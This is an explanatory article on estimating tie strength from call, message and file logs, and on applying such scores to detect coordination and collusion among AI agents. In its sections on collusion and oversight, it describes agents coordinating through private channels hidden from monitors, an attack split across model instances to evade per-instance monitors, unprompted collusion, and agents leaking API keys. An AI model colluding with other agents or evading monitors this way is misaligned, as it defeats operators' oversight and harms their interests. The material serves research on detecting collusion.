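# Estimating tie strength from several communication channels, and using it to detect coordination among AI agents

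## Ties, traces and AI agents that act together

Tie strength is a measure of how close two people are. Sociologists have used it since the 1970s to study how people find jobs, how news spreads and how communities hold together. Early researchers measured it mostly by asking people about their friends. Phones and social media later let researchers also use records of people's calls, messages and reactions to one another. A researcher can compute a score for each pair of people from these records by counting their contacts of each kind, multiplying each count by a weight, and adding up the results.

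AI agents leave similar records. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, searching the web or writing to another agent. Developers now often run several agents together. The operator (the person or company that runs them) may want to know which agents work closely with each other, and whether any do so against the operator's wishes. One way to investigate is to score ties between agents the way sociologists score ties between people.

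### Tie strength between people

The usual definition comes from a sociologist, Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*. It makes strength a "(probably linear) combination" of the time two people give to the tie, its emotional intensity, its intimacy (by which Granovetter meant mutual confiding) and the services they do for each other. Written out, a linear combination looks like this:

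strength = w₁ × time + w₂ × intensity + w₃ × intimacy + w₄ × services

Granovetter put no numbers on the weights and left them to later empirical work. His argument only required that most people could roughly agree whether a tie was strong, weak or absent. He argued that the stronger the tie between two people, the more of their acquaintances they share, so links between separate circles tend to be weak.

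Granovetter expected the four elements to be partly independent but highly correlated. The more closely they correlate, the less the weights matter, because any weighting then ranks ties in nearly the same order. When the elements differ, the ranking depends on the weights. Granovetter gave the example of someone who buys a newspaper from the same vendor every morning, and counted that tie as absent, although a log of purchases would show daily contact. Some anthropologists had proposed another sign of strength, the number of different things a relationship involves. Granovetter agreed that most ties involving several things would be strong, but pointed out that a tie involving only one can be strong too.

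Later researchers added to the list. In *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (2009), Gilbert and Karahalios listed seven dimensions, including emotional support and social distance, and fitted weights to people's own ratings of their Facebook friends.

It is harder to decide which observable facts count as evidence of tie strength. *Measuring Tie Strength* (Marsden and Campbell, 1984) examined this question with survey data about friendships and separated indicators of strength from predictors. An indicator is a feature of the tie itself that reflects its strength, while a predictor is a circumstance that makes a strong tie more likely. A chapter of an online networks textbook, also called *The Strength of Weak Ties*, lists closeness, frequency of contact, duration and exchange of support as indicators. It includes roles such as friend or co-worker, and similarities between the two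 people, among the predictors.

Marsden and Campbell concluded that felt closeness was the best indicator of tie strength. They found problems with frequency and duration of contact, and only a modest relation between the predictors and strength. The problems come partly from what they called contamination, where a predictor raises or lowers an indicator without changing the strength of the tie. For example, two people who share an office see each other every weekday even if they dislike each other. *Association of indicators and predictors of tie strength* (1998) later supported the finding of contamination. These results are a problem for anyone who works from logs, which contain plenty of data on frequency and duration but very little on closeness.

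It is also easy to confuse a predictor of a tie with the tie itself. *Tie Strength*, another chapter of the textbook, warns against sliding from "people who share a lot of similarities often have strong ties" to "similar ties are strong ties". The warning applies more strongly to AI agents, because two agents that run on the same model with the same instructions are about as similar as two actors can be, yet they may never have exchanged a message.

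### Traces and channels

A digital trace is a record that activity leaves on a system, such as an entry in a message log, a file read or an upvote. A channel is one kind of interaction that leaves its own traces, such as direct messages or shared files. Most people who know each other use several channels, as do most agents that work together, so anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each channel counts. A channel weight is the number that expresses how much a channel counts.

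Mattie, Engø-Monsen and colleagues (2017) made that decision in two ways in *The Social Bow Tie*. Their first data set came from surveys in 75 Indian villages, which asked about twelve kinds of relationship, including lending money, giving advice and going to temple together. They defined tie strength as the number of kinds that a pair reported, so each kind had a weight of one. Their second data set, from a European mobile phone company, recorded the number of calls, the minutes they lasted, and the number of text and multimedia messages between each pair of customers on each day over three months of 2013. Here they defined tie strength as total minutes of calls, which gave texts a weight of zero.

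They then divided the minutes a pair shared by each person's total call time, because an hour on the phone means less from someone who talks all day than from someone who rarely calls. This gives each tie two numbers, one for each person, which can differ a good deal.

### Several agents in one deployment

A multi-agent deployment is a set of AI agents that share a task or platform and can affect one another. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) studied such deployments, in which up to sixteen coding agents, all running the same model, solved a programming task in a shared workspace. Each agent had one tool for sending messages, another for collecting them, and tools for reading and writing files.

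In a small example run, agent 1 starts by sending two messages. Agent 2 writes the specification into a shared file, and two other agents read it. Agents 3 and 4 agree by message on how their parts will fit together, and agent 4 writes the finished program. Every step leaves a trace with a time and a size, and each message also has a sender and a recipient.

Even a run this small contains several kinds of contact. Agents 3 and 4 wrote to each other directly. Agent 2 reached two readers through a file without addressing either. Those two readers used the same text, but reading it did not put them in contact with each other. Anyone computing a tie score has to choose a value for each of these cases, because the log doesn't determine it.

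Some deployed agents share a platform without working as a team. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook, a public social platform where only AI agents take part and more than two million are registered. They post, comment, mention one another and upvote. They have no common task, so there is no plan of who should be in touch with whom that an observer could compare with the traces.

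### Interaction, coordination and collusion

Agents interact when something one of them does reaches another. They coordinate when their actions depend on one another, whether or not anyone objects. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents had a shared message board and a limited number of queries for learning how certain functions behave. In most runs with the model Fable, each agent looked at the empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, so the agents hardly coordinated. In another case, one agent proposed which inputs affect each other, two more built models of those effects, and a fourth combined their work with everyone's observations to produce its answer. Timing also mattered, which a count of messages alone would miss. Four agents running the model Astra first shared results when they had used seven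 of their eight queries per function, which left little to plan together.

Collusion is coordination that gives the agents involved an advantage their developers or operators did not intend. This wording is close to that used by investigators of a 2026 incident in which agents turned a small public wiki into a message board. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, quotes the investigators describing agents that cooperate to gain an advantage "in a way their developers did not intend". On this definition, whether coordination is collusion depends on its purpose and whether it was permitted, and the pattern of contact may be perfectly ordinary. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) builds a test around this difficulty. In its simulated committees, some agents receive private instructions and a private channel to push through a bad decision,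 while others receive both for an honest reason.

Agents can also collude without being told to. *Colosseum* (2026) uses a number, λ, for the strength of collusive influence on a group of agents, and distinguishes the value the experimenter specified from the value observed in the agents' behaviour. Collusion is unprompted when the specified value is zero and the observed value is above zero.

Collusion can also be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion the agents communicate, openly or in secret, which leaves traces if someone logs the channel. In tacit collusion they settle into a mutually profitable pattern by watching and responding to each other's moves, as pricing programs did in experiments that Murtuza cites. Because there are no messages to count, a score based on contacts may be close to zero even when the agents' behaviour is perfectly coordinated.

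### From logged events to a finding of collusion

Anyone who starts from a log and ends with an accusation has made three separate inferences:

1. From logged events to a tie. This can fail because the log misses some contacts, or because the weights let a busy but trivial channel drown out a quiet and important one.
2. From a tie to coordination. This can fail because agents may exchange a great deal and still decide separately, while agents with a common cause, such as the same model, prompt or source, may act alike without contact.
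3. From coordination to collusion. This can fail because operators usually want their agents to coordinate, and honest and dishonest coordination can leave the same traces.

A missing channel produces a wrong tie estimate, which sends the search for coordination to the wrong pair of agents. Even careful logging can miss a channel. Destefanis and Aste recorded every message and every use of the file tools, but an agent that opened a file through the command line left no link in their network.

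### Why an overseer would want a map of ties

Monitoring agents one at a time can miss collusion, which is a reason to look at the ties between them. Mohsin and Rahman argue that every message can look fine on its own, and that only the overall pattern reveals the collusion. They cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together, which a good map of ties would show.

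Monitoring what agents say in public has limits too. In 57% of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote, so a monitor reading the discussion had little to find. The colluders talked in a private channel hidden from the monitor. Recording just who used the channel would have given an overseer a reason to look closer, but honest groups with private channels would have drawn the same attention.

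Agents that cooperate may also do more damage than the same number working alone. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, put two attackers among five agents and measured how often the team chose a wrong answer. With one model, the more effective of two attacks by independent attackers succeeded in 31.6% of cases, while the most effective attack by cooperating attackers succeeded in 46.4%. The attackers' instructions also differed in other ways, so cooperation may not account for the whole gap.

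### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have checked a tie-strength score built from several channels of AI agents' activity against known collusion. GroupGuard comes nearest. In that system an auditing agent labels each message as support, questioning or information and draws a graph whose links carry weights for the intensity of the interaction. It then picks out clusters of agents that endorse one another heavily, and gives each cluster a suspicion score:

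suspicion = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

Loyalty is the average weight of support between members of the cluster, and aggression is the average weight of their questioning of outsiders. Tao and colleagues set α to 0.5. They had planted the attackers themselves, so they had ground truth about who was colluding.

Against attackers who tried to create a false consensus, the graph alone reached an accuracy of 63.4%. Adding trick questions designed to make attackers reveal themselves raised it to 83.2%. The 63.4% is weak evidence for the graph, because if accuracy counts agents one by one, a detector that flagged none of the five agents would have scored 60%. The attackers were also told to endorse each other immediately and explicitly, which is what the loyalty term measures. The graph covers only one channel, the conversation, so the result doesn't show how to combine messages with files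 or shared tools.

Other detectors aim to measure something else. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares several methods that use graphs of agents' communication to flag abnormal agents instead of scoring the ties between them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists methods that audit agents' outputs and behaviour, including one that models their interactions as execution graphs, but its own method examines the models' internal states.

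The idea that tie strength could expose collusion among AI agents is an inference from two separate literatures. Studies of people have compared tie-strength scores with what people report about their own relationships, while studies of collusion among agents have mostly tested detectors on colluders that the researchers planted. Nobody has yet shown that these tie-strength scores can find groups of colluding agents.

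Two elements of Granovetter's definition of tie strength, time and reciprocal services, have fairly clear counterparts in an agent log: the number of exchanges, and the files or answers that agents supply to each other. Emotional intensity and mutual confiding have no obvious counterpart, yet Marsden and Campbell trusted closeness most as an indicator of tie strength. It makes more sense to call a tie between agents strong if cutting it would change what they do, and the number of messages they exchange is only a rough guide to that.

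## How tie strength between people is estimated from several channels

Researchers usually estimate tie strength from logs in four steps. They collect the contacts between each pair of people on each channel, turn those contacts into numbers, combine the numbers into one score, and check the scores against information about the relationships from another source.

### From a log to a score

A phone company's log lists calls in chronological order, with the caller, recipient, start time and length of each. The analyst chooses a period, often a few months, and groups the calls by pair of people. Text messages, emails or comments between the same two people go into a separate list for each channel.

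Each list then has to become one or more numbers, which statisticians call features. These are common ones:

| Feature | What the analyst computes |
|---|---|
| Count | Number of contacts in the period |
| Talk time | Total length of the calls |
| Recency | Days since the last contact |
| Age of the tie | Days since the first recorded contact |
| Reciprocity | How evenly the two people share the work of starting contact |
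| Regularity | Number of different days with at least one contact |

An increase from 0 to 10 messages suggests a bigger change in a relationship than an increase from 1,000 to 1,010, which suggests almost no change. An analyst may therefore take the logarithm of a count, which shrinks the differences between large numbers. Gilbert and Karahalios did this with every variable in their Facebook study.

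The score is then a weighted sum:

s(i, j) = Σ_c w_c × f_c(x_ijc)

Here i and j are the two people, and x_ijc is the list of contacts between them on channel c. The function f_c turns that list into a number, w_c is the channel's weight, and Σ_c sums over all channels. If an analyst takes several features from one channel, such as the number of calls and their total length, each feature gets its own weight. The formula is Granovetter's linear combination with observable channels in place of his four elements.

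Frequent calls may indicate a stronger tie when two people also have friends in common, but a plain sum can't account for this. An analyst can instead multiply call frequency by the number of mutual friends and give the product its own weight, which statisticians call an interaction. Another option is a machine-learning method such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and has no single weight for each channel.

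### Where the weights come from

An analyst can set the weights by hand, most simply by giving every channel a weight of one. This requires no knowledge of the real relationships, but it lets the busiest channel dominate the total. In the student phone records used in *A Machine Learning Approach to Predicting Continuous Tie Strengths* (Flamino, Szymanski and colleagues, 2021), text messages made up 94% of events, so the total of calls and texts was nearly a count of texts.

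A researcher can also fit the weights to survey answers in which people say how close they are to certain others. If the answers are ratings on a scale, the usual method is linear regression, which finds the weights that minimise the squared differences between scores and ratings. If the answers are yes or no, logistic regression turns the score s into a probability of "yes", p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and finds the weights that make the actual answers most likely.

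Where no survey exists, some researchers use a structural proxy, which estimates tie strength from the surrounding network. They usually use the share of contacts that two people have in common, because Granovetter argued that people with stronger ties share more acquaintances. This method can be applied to millions of ties at once, but it depends on Granovetter's argument being right.

### Weights fitted to people's own ratings

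Gilbert and Karahalios invited 35 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, to a lab to rate a random selection of their Facebook friends. For each friend, participants used a slider to answer five questions, starting with how strong the relationship was. They rated 2,184 friendships in total. While they answered, a script collected 74 variables about each pair, such as the number of private messages and the distance between their home towns.

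The fitted model's predictions for the general question of strength differed from participants' ratings by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gilbert and Karahalios divided friends into strong and weak at the average, the model classified 87.2% of them correctly. They measured this on the same friendships they had used to fit the weights, and argued that the model was too constrained to need a separate test. But the model had 67 variables and many interaction terms, so its weights probably fit these 35 people better than they would fit anyone else.

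The two largest weights, on a common scale, were for days since the last communication (−0.76) and days since the first (0.755). The weight for the number of words exchanged on each other's public walls was much smaller (0.299). The first two weights are large partly because the researchers gave extreme values to pairs of friends who had never communicated on Facebook, so a single message changed the predicted strength a lot.

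Gilbert and Karahalios also added up the weights within each of their seven dimensions. Intimacy had the largest share, 32.8% of the total, which they saw as matching Marsden and Campbell's finding about closeness. However, they counted days since the last communication as part of intimacy, which weakens the match because a recent message is not much evidence of felt closeness.

The researchers then interviewed participants about the friendships that the model had predicted worst. One participant had rated a friend 0.96 against a prediction of 0.47, because the two kept in touch by phone, email and instant messages instead of Facebook. Another had rated a former neighbour 0.80 against a prediction of 0.28, because they usually talked through the Facebook account of the neighbour's three-year-old son. A third had rated a former partner 0.60 against a prediction of 0.11, hoping to revive the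 friendship after about six years of near silence. Records from other channels would have helped with the first case, but probably no log would have helped with the last.

### How much fitted weights add to a simple count

An analyst who has no ground truth can't fit weights, so it matters how much worse a plain count would do. *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior* (Jones, Settle and colleagues, 2013) compared fitted weights with a plain count on Facebook. The researchers recruited users through adverts and asked them to name their closest friends in real life. For 789 people, they could match the first friend named to a Facebook account. They paired that friend with a random one of the person's other Facebook friends, and counted the interactions the person had directed at each over six months. On average, people had sent 27 private messages to their closest friend and fewer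 than one to the random friend.

A logistic regression with 14 variables distinguished the two kinds of friend with 84% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.92 on pairs not used to fit it. When Jones and colleagues instead added up eight kinds of interaction without weights, accuracy fell to 82% and the AUROC to 0.90.

They attribute the success of simple counts to what sociologists call media multiplexity, which means that people who use one channel a lot with someone tend to use others with them too. That would also explain why the weights made so little difference, since weights matter less when channels are correlated. In these data, for instance, the numbers of likes and comments had a correlation of 0.65.

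Jones and colleagues found no evidence for their expectation that private messages would reveal more than public ones. Public wall posts alone gave 76% accuracy and private messages alone gave 75%. But most friends on Facebook have little reason to hide that they are close, so the result is not evidence about people or agents who want to hide a tie.

A channel with a low fitted weight may still be a good sign of a tie, because the weight measures only what one more contact adds when all the other features stay the same. A wall post had a weight of 0.360 and a private message only 0.111, although the two channels worked about equally well on their own. Closest friends sent roughly four messages for every wall post, so each message counted for less. Likes correlated strongly with closeness on their own, but their weight was slightly below zero because comments and the other channels already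 carried the same information.

To see how the model works, take two people of the same age and different sex, with ten messages, two wall posts and five comments from one to the other and nothing else on record. The model also has a constant of −1.873, so

s = −1.873 + (10 × 0.111) + (2 × 0.360) + (5 × 0.039) = 0.152

and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.152)), or about 0.54.

That 54% applies only to a test where half of all pairs are closest friends, a far larger share than in a real friend list. The model correctly picked 582 of the 789 closest friends and wrongly picked 47 of the 789 others, a false-alarm rate of 6%. If someone has 150 Facebook friends and one is the closest, 6% of the other 149 is about nine people, so fewer than one in ten of the model's picks would be the closest friend. Many of the nine might still be good friends, but the same arithmetic applies whenever an analyst searches many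 pairs for a few special ones.

### Using the same weights on another platform

Weights fitted on one platform would be far more useful if they also worked on others. In *Predicting Tie Strength in a New Medium*, Gilbert (2012) took the largest weights from the Facebook model and applied them to Twitter almost unchanged. Gilbert replaced words exchanged on the wall with words exchanged in public replies, and private inbox messages with direct messages. Difference in education had no counterpart on Twitter, so Gilbert substituted difference in follower count and gave it a new weight.

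The test ran on We Meddle, a public website used by 2,114 people from 52 countries. The site sorted the accounts each user followed into an inner circle of strong ties and an outer circle of weak ones, and users could remove anyone who didn't belong. Gilbert looked at the 236 users who made at least one correction and saved at least one list. They removed 1,105 of 14,075 accounts, or 7.85%. Because users could not add people the model missed, Gilbert doubled this figure to 15.7% and treated it as an upper bound on the error rate. The Facebook model's error rate was close to this, at 12 to 13%.

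The true error rate was probably higher, for two reasons. Users may have left some mistakes uncorrected, as Gilbert acknowledged. The lists also left out everyone whose score was within half a standard deviation of the average, the people a model is most likely to misplace, whereas the Facebook figure included them. Even so, the weights kept much of their predictive value on a platform where, unlike on Facebook, anyone could write to anyone.

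Gilbert found simple counts much less useful than Jones and colleagues did. Gilbert estimated that a rule calling a tie strong once it reached some minimum number of messages would be right at most 61% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline guess and nearly 90% for the full model. The results are compatible because the tasks differed. Jones and colleagues added up eight kinds of interaction to identify which of two friends was the closest, and the other was usually someone the person hardly ever contacted. Gilbert's rule used a single count to divide friends in general into strong and weak ties. Counts seem to identify the strongest ties quite well but sort the rest poorly.

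### Errors in call and message logs

Many studies of phone records have used the amount of contact as a measure of tie strength without checking it against the actual relationships. *You Never Call, You Never Write* (Wiese, Min and colleagues, 2015) compared call and text logs from 36 people with information about their actual relationships. Frequent or long contact was likely to mean a strong tie. But using the logs to separate strong ties from weak ones still produced many errors, and follow-up interviews suggested that the problem was fundamental.

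An analyst can infer very little from a lack of recorded contact. Flatmates, for example, may rarely phone each other because they talk at home. A high score is therefore better evidence of a strong tie than a low score is of a weak one, at least when the log covers only some of the channels people use.

Adding channels should improve estimates of tie strength. *Analyzing the Influence of Instant Messaging on User Relationship Estimation* (Dwarakanath, Charrier and colleagues, 2016) combined calls, text messages and instant messages. Twelve people installed an app on their phones for a month, and eight supplied usable data, with 7,191 communication events and ratings of 249 contacts. Most of the events, 6,265, were instant messages, but only incoming ones, because the app copied them from the phone's notifications. Participants answered four questions about each contact, each on a scale up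 to 100, and a tie counted as strong if the total reached 320.

A random forest with 75 features separated strong from weak ties with 76% accuracy. This sounds respectable until one looks at the mix of ties. Only 72 were strong and 177 were weak, so a program that called every tie weak would have been right 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of ties that the classifier labels correctly, and p_e is the share it would label correctly by chance, given how often each label occurs. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the program that always answers "weak" would score 0. Dwarakanath and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.42, which means the classifier achieved 42% of the possible improvement over chance. With their accuracy of 0.758, this implies a chance level of about 0.58.

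Kappa also shows what the extra channels contributed, which accuracy doesn't. With messages alone, accuracy was 75%, almost the same as with all the data, but kappa dropped to 0.23 and the classifier found only 33% of the strong ties instead of 64%. With calls alone, accuracy was 76% and kappa was 0.37. When the researchers looked for only the 38 "very strong" ties, accuracy rose to 80%, but calling every tie weak would have been 85% accurate. This problem would be worse for anyone looking for a few colluding agents among many honest ones.

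These figures are rough because the study had only eight participants. The researchers also divided contacts at random between fitting and testing, so the classifier could learn a participant's habits from some contacts and apply them to that participant's other contacts. Its accuracy might be lower for a new person.

The same study suggests that a single weight for each channel may be too simple. Family members and colleagues tended to call, while friends and people who shared a hobby preferred instant messages. Weights fitted mainly to friendships would probably underrate family ties. Sorting contacts by type first might help. In *Show Me Your Phone, I Will Tell You Who Your Friends Are*, Reinhardt, Engelmann and colleagues (2015) did this from phone and email records with about 86% accuracy, though a contact's type doesn't show how close the two people are.

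### Message content

Counting interactions treats a quarrel the same as a friendly chat. Gilbert found that the Twitter model was often wrong about intensely negative relationships, and a few annoyed users wrote to ask why an ex-partner had appeared in their inner circle.

Gilbert and Karahalios tried to account for content by counting words from a dictionary. They treated words about subjects such as family, health and money as signs of intimacy, and words such as "sweetheart" as signs of emotional support. Intimate words on the wall received a weight of 0.111 and positive words in private messages 0.135, both less than half the weight of the total number of words on the wall. Even these weights may overstate what content adds, because people who write more to each other use more words of every kind.

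An average per message avoids that problem. Dwarakanath and colleagues used the average number of emoticons per instant message, which was the second most informative feature for identifying very strong ties, after the number of different channels the two people used.

### Timing and regularity

The total number of calls between two people leaves out when the calls happened. Twenty calls on one afternoon may all concern the same broken boiler, while twenty calls over four months suggest a lasting relationship. In *Going beyond communication intensity for estimating tie strengths in social networks*, Ureña-Carrion, Saramäki and Kivelä (2020) tested how much this timing information matters. They used four months of records from a European phone company in 2007, with about 6.5 million customers and 26.4 million ties between them.

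They had no survey, so they used the share of common contacts, called neighbourhood overlap:

O_ij = |N_i ∩ N_j| / |N_i ∪ N_j|

N_i is the set of people i has contact with. The top of the fraction counts the contacts the two people share, and the bottom counts everyone who is a contact of either. If one person has ten contacts, the other has eight, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/15, or 0.2. The measure also included contacts who used other phone companies, so it didn't depend on who was a customer.

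From the times of the calls they computed several kinds of feature:

- **Active periods:** the number of days, or hours, with at least one call.
- **Bursts:** the number of separate runs of calls, where a gap of more than 26 hours starts a new run.
- **Burstiness:** B = (σ − τ) / (σ + τ), where τ is the average gap between calls and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. It is −1 for perfectly regular calls, 0 for calls at random times, and close to 1 for calls that come in tight clusters.
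- **Temporal stability:** the time between the first and last calls in the period.
- **Weekly profile:** how the pair's calls spread over the hours of the week.

Ureña-Carrion and colleagues then tried to predict whether a tie had high or low overlap, first using one feature at a time. Nine features predicted this better on average than the number of calls. The best simple measure was the number of days with a call. Pairs who made more of their calls on weekend afternoons tended to have more contacts in common, while pairs who called late at night tended to have fewer.

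Even with all the features, prediction was only moderate, with a best score of 0.457 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The number of days with a call alone had about two-thirds of the predictive power of the full set.

The number of active days, meaning days with any communication, also did well in the small study by Dwarakanath and colleagues, which used survey ratings instead of overlap. It was the most informative single feature for separating strong ties from weak ones. When there are several channels, a day counts once whether the two people called, texted or did both, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how many texts are worth one call.

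Flamino and colleagues went further and used the whole sequence of calls and texts. They had 7.5 million of these from students at the University of Notre Dame, up to 196 of whom took part at once. Each semester the students listed up to 20 people they spent a lot of time with, and the researchers used the survey answers to rank these people by closeness. Their models compared two of a student's contacts at a time and predicted which one was closer. The strength of a tie was the share of that contact's comparisons in which the model predicted the contact to be the closer one.

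The researchers scored each predicted ranking by its agreement with the survey, using a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. Random order scored 0.037, and ranking by the total number of calls and texts scored 0.363. A random forest that combined volume, frequency, recency and the age of the tie scored 0.450. A neural network that processed the contacts in order scored 0.481, although its lead over the random forest was about as large as the reported variation in the scores. Both models did better when calls and texts were kept separate, which is evidence that the rarer channel carried information that a combined total loses.

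### Why survey closeness and shared contacts are different targets

A survey measures how one person regards another, and the other person might answer differently. The answer also depends on the question. In the Facebook study, participants' ratings of a friendship's strength had a correlation of 0.69 with how they would feel about asking that friend for a $100 loan, but only 0.45 with how helpful the friend would be in a job search. Weights fitted to one of these questions would not be the best weights for another.

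Neighbourhood overlap measures the proportion of contacts that two people have in common. It is the same for both people and can be measured without asking them. Ureña-Carrion and colleagues treated tie strength as a hidden quantity that affects both how people call each other and how many contacts they share. On that assumption, a feature that predicts overlap well must also be a good sign of tie strength. But a shared workplace could produce the same pattern even if the two people aren't close, which is the kind of contamination Marsden and Campbell worried about.

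Several errors in the survey-based studies arose because people can share many friends without being close. One of Gilbert and Karahalios's participants rated a former schoolmate he barely knew 0. The model predicted 0.44, because the two had a few dozen friends in common and many of those friendships were fairly strong. On Twitter, the accounts that Gilbert's model wrongly placed in the inner circle belonged disproportionately to large clusters of connected people. Flamino and colleagues found that overlap alone scored 0.064 against the students' own rankings, barely better than random order. Their test put overlap at a disadvantage, however, because they had full records only for students in the study and could not see most of the contacts of everyone else.

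A third kind of ground truth gives different results again. In *Detecting Strong Ties Using Network Motifs*, Rotabi, Kamath and colleagues called a tie between two Twitter users strong if each had the other's number in an imported phone book. The standard features from earlier work, including those with the highest weights in the Facebook study, predicted these ties with 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy reached 87% when they instead used small patterns of links among three or more users, combining Twitter connections with known phone-book ties. Two people who have each other's numbers may talk only by phone, leaving few Twitter interactions to count.

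Both of the usual targets for fitting channel weights, reported closeness and overlap in contacts, are problematic for AI agents. It isn't clear what an agent's answer to a question about closeness would mean. Overlap is easy to compute from a message log, but in a small team where every agent writes to every other, all pairs have almost the same contacts, so overlap hardly varies. A researcher would need another target, such as the effect of cutting a link.

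## What the logs of AI agents record

An operator can record nearly everything its agents do, because every message, file access and web search passes through software. But the operator still has to decide what each event indicates about the relation between two agents, and even which agents to count as separate actors.

### The agents' channels

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The number of tokens an agent uses for an action is therefore a convenient measure of the action's cost.

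| Channel | What one event shows | Cost to the agent | Agents it links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | One agent addressed another | Tokens for the text, again for each recipient | Two |
| Broadcast | One agent addressed the whole team | Tokens for the text, once | One to many |
| Shared file | One agent wrote something that others may read | Tokens for one write and for each read | One writer to any number of readers |
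| Tool call | An agent used a program or service | Tokens for the request, sometimes a fee or part of a quota | None directly |
| Public post or comment | An agent published text, perhaps in reply | Tokens for the text | A post has no fixed audience; a comment links two |
| Vote | An agent approved or disapproved of a post | Almost nothing | Voter to author |

A direct message has a recorded sender and recipient, so it is the easiest event to turn into a tie. The record doesn't show that the recipient read the message, though. In the coding teams that Destefanis and Aste studied, agents saw their messages only when they called a tool to collect them.

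Any number of agents can read a file after its writer has finished. Destefanis and Aste therefore drew each run as a network of both agents and files. A write links an agent to a file, and a read links a file to an agent. Each link also records the number of tokens used. To get ties between agents, an analyst has to convert these links, for example by connecting a file's writer to each of its readers but not the readers to one another.

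Tool calls and votes are less direct evidence of contact, because two agents can query the same database or upvote the same post without addressing each other.

### Which parts of tie strength carry over

Time is the first of Granovetter's four elements, and it is informative about people because an evening spent with one friend can't be spent with another. Time limits agents less, since an agent can answer within seconds and its operator can run many copies at once. Agents may instead be limited by a token budget or a cap on messages. An analyst could divide the text one agent sends another by the sender's total output, as Mattie and colleagues did with call minutes, but the result would depend on a budget that the operator chose.

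Emotional intensity is harder to find. A program can score the tone of a message, but if agents are friendly to everyone, tone won't distinguish one tie from another. For agents, the counterpart of mutual confiding may be sharing secrets that could harm their owners. The technology site Neowin reported that some private messages between agents on Moltbook contained API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid service. Sending a key exposes the owner to loss, but an agent might do it through carelessness. Reciprocal services, the fourth element, are the easiest to find in a log.

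A simulation can avoid the problem of measurement by defining tie strength itself. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, had 30 agents discuss climate change for 15 rounds. They defined two channels. One agent addresses another by sending a private message or mentioning it publicly, and engages with another by commenting or voting on what it wrote. Contact on either channel triggers an update of the tie:

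- after contact: new strength = old strength + min(Δ, (1 − old strength) × (e − ξ))
- after a round without contact: new strength = (1 − δ) × old strength

Here e is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the contact, combining novelty, reciprocity, approval and emotional tone. Only the part of e above a minimum ξ counts. Δ is the largest increase allowed in one round, and δ is the rate of decay. If a tie has strength 0.4, the contact scores 0.7, and ξ and Δ are both 0.2, the second term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This exceeds Δ, so the tie rises by only 0.2, to 0.6. With δ at 0.1, one silent round then reduces it to 0.54.

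The researchers then applied a cut-off to the final strengths to produce a simple network of ties. The network's density and clustering changed considerably with the cut-off, though they changed less when a language model scored the text instead of the formula. The researchers could not check independently which cut-off was right, because in this simulation the rule itself defines which ties are strong.

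### Messages and files in 1,902 coding runs

Destefanis and Aste recorded what agents did without setting a rule for which agents should be close to each other. They gave teams two kinds of programming task. In the distributed task, each agent received part of a specification and the team had to piece it together. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbours on how the steps would connect. They varied the size of the team, whether one agent's prompt named it coordinator, and whether the team could, could not or had to coordinate through shared files. They ran most configurations ten times, always with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

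The number of messages grew much faster than team size. On the chained task, it grew as the number of agents to the power 1.92, so doubling a team multiplied its messages by about 3.8. In one series of runs on the distributed task, it rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight.

Most of this growth came from an early round of introductions. As teams grew from two agents to eight, the number of sender-recipient pairs rose from two to 56, and the number of messages per pair fell from about three to 1.27. In one collection of distributed runs, 90% of the pairs that ever made contact had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In another collection, eight-agent teams took about three-fifths of the period to reach 90%. Destefanis and Aste didn't analyse what these messages contained, so "introduction" means only a pair's first contact.

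A single message is weak evidence of a tie, because agents in a new team may write to everyone once. Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as lasting contacts only if one had sent the other at least two messages. By that standard, the average agent in a team of eight had 5.47 lasting contacts out of a possible seven on the distributed task, but 2.99 on the chained task. The agents ran on the same model on both tasks, so the difference reflects the task.

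The largest teams mostly used broadcasts. On a sixteen-step version of the chained task, teams of eight and teams of sixteen both sent about 47 messages per run, but direct messages (those sent to a named agent) fell from 34.6 in the teams of eight to 12.2 in the teams of sixteen, while broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0. All twenty of the sixteen-agent teams completed the task, though twelve of them used only broadcasts. A score based on direct messages would show no ties in those twelve teams.

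The rules about files had a similar effect. When eight agents on the distributed task had to coordinate through files, they used about 42% fewer output tokens than when files were optional, because one write replaced many messages. A quarter of the teams under this rule sent no messages. On the chained task, the same rule raised output tokens by about 10% with eight agents, because those teams already passed their work through files. A fall in messages between two agents may therefore mean only that they have switched to another channel.

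Agents that contribute little can also send many messages. The distributed task had four parts, so in teams of eight where each part went to one agent, four agents had none. In the eight-agent runs, the agents without a part sent 62% of all messages, an average of 13.7 each compared with 8.4 for the others. They had to ask for everything they wanted to know. Ranking agents by messages sent would put them at the centre of the team. Cutting their links would change what they did, since they depended on the answers, but might make little difference to the finished program.

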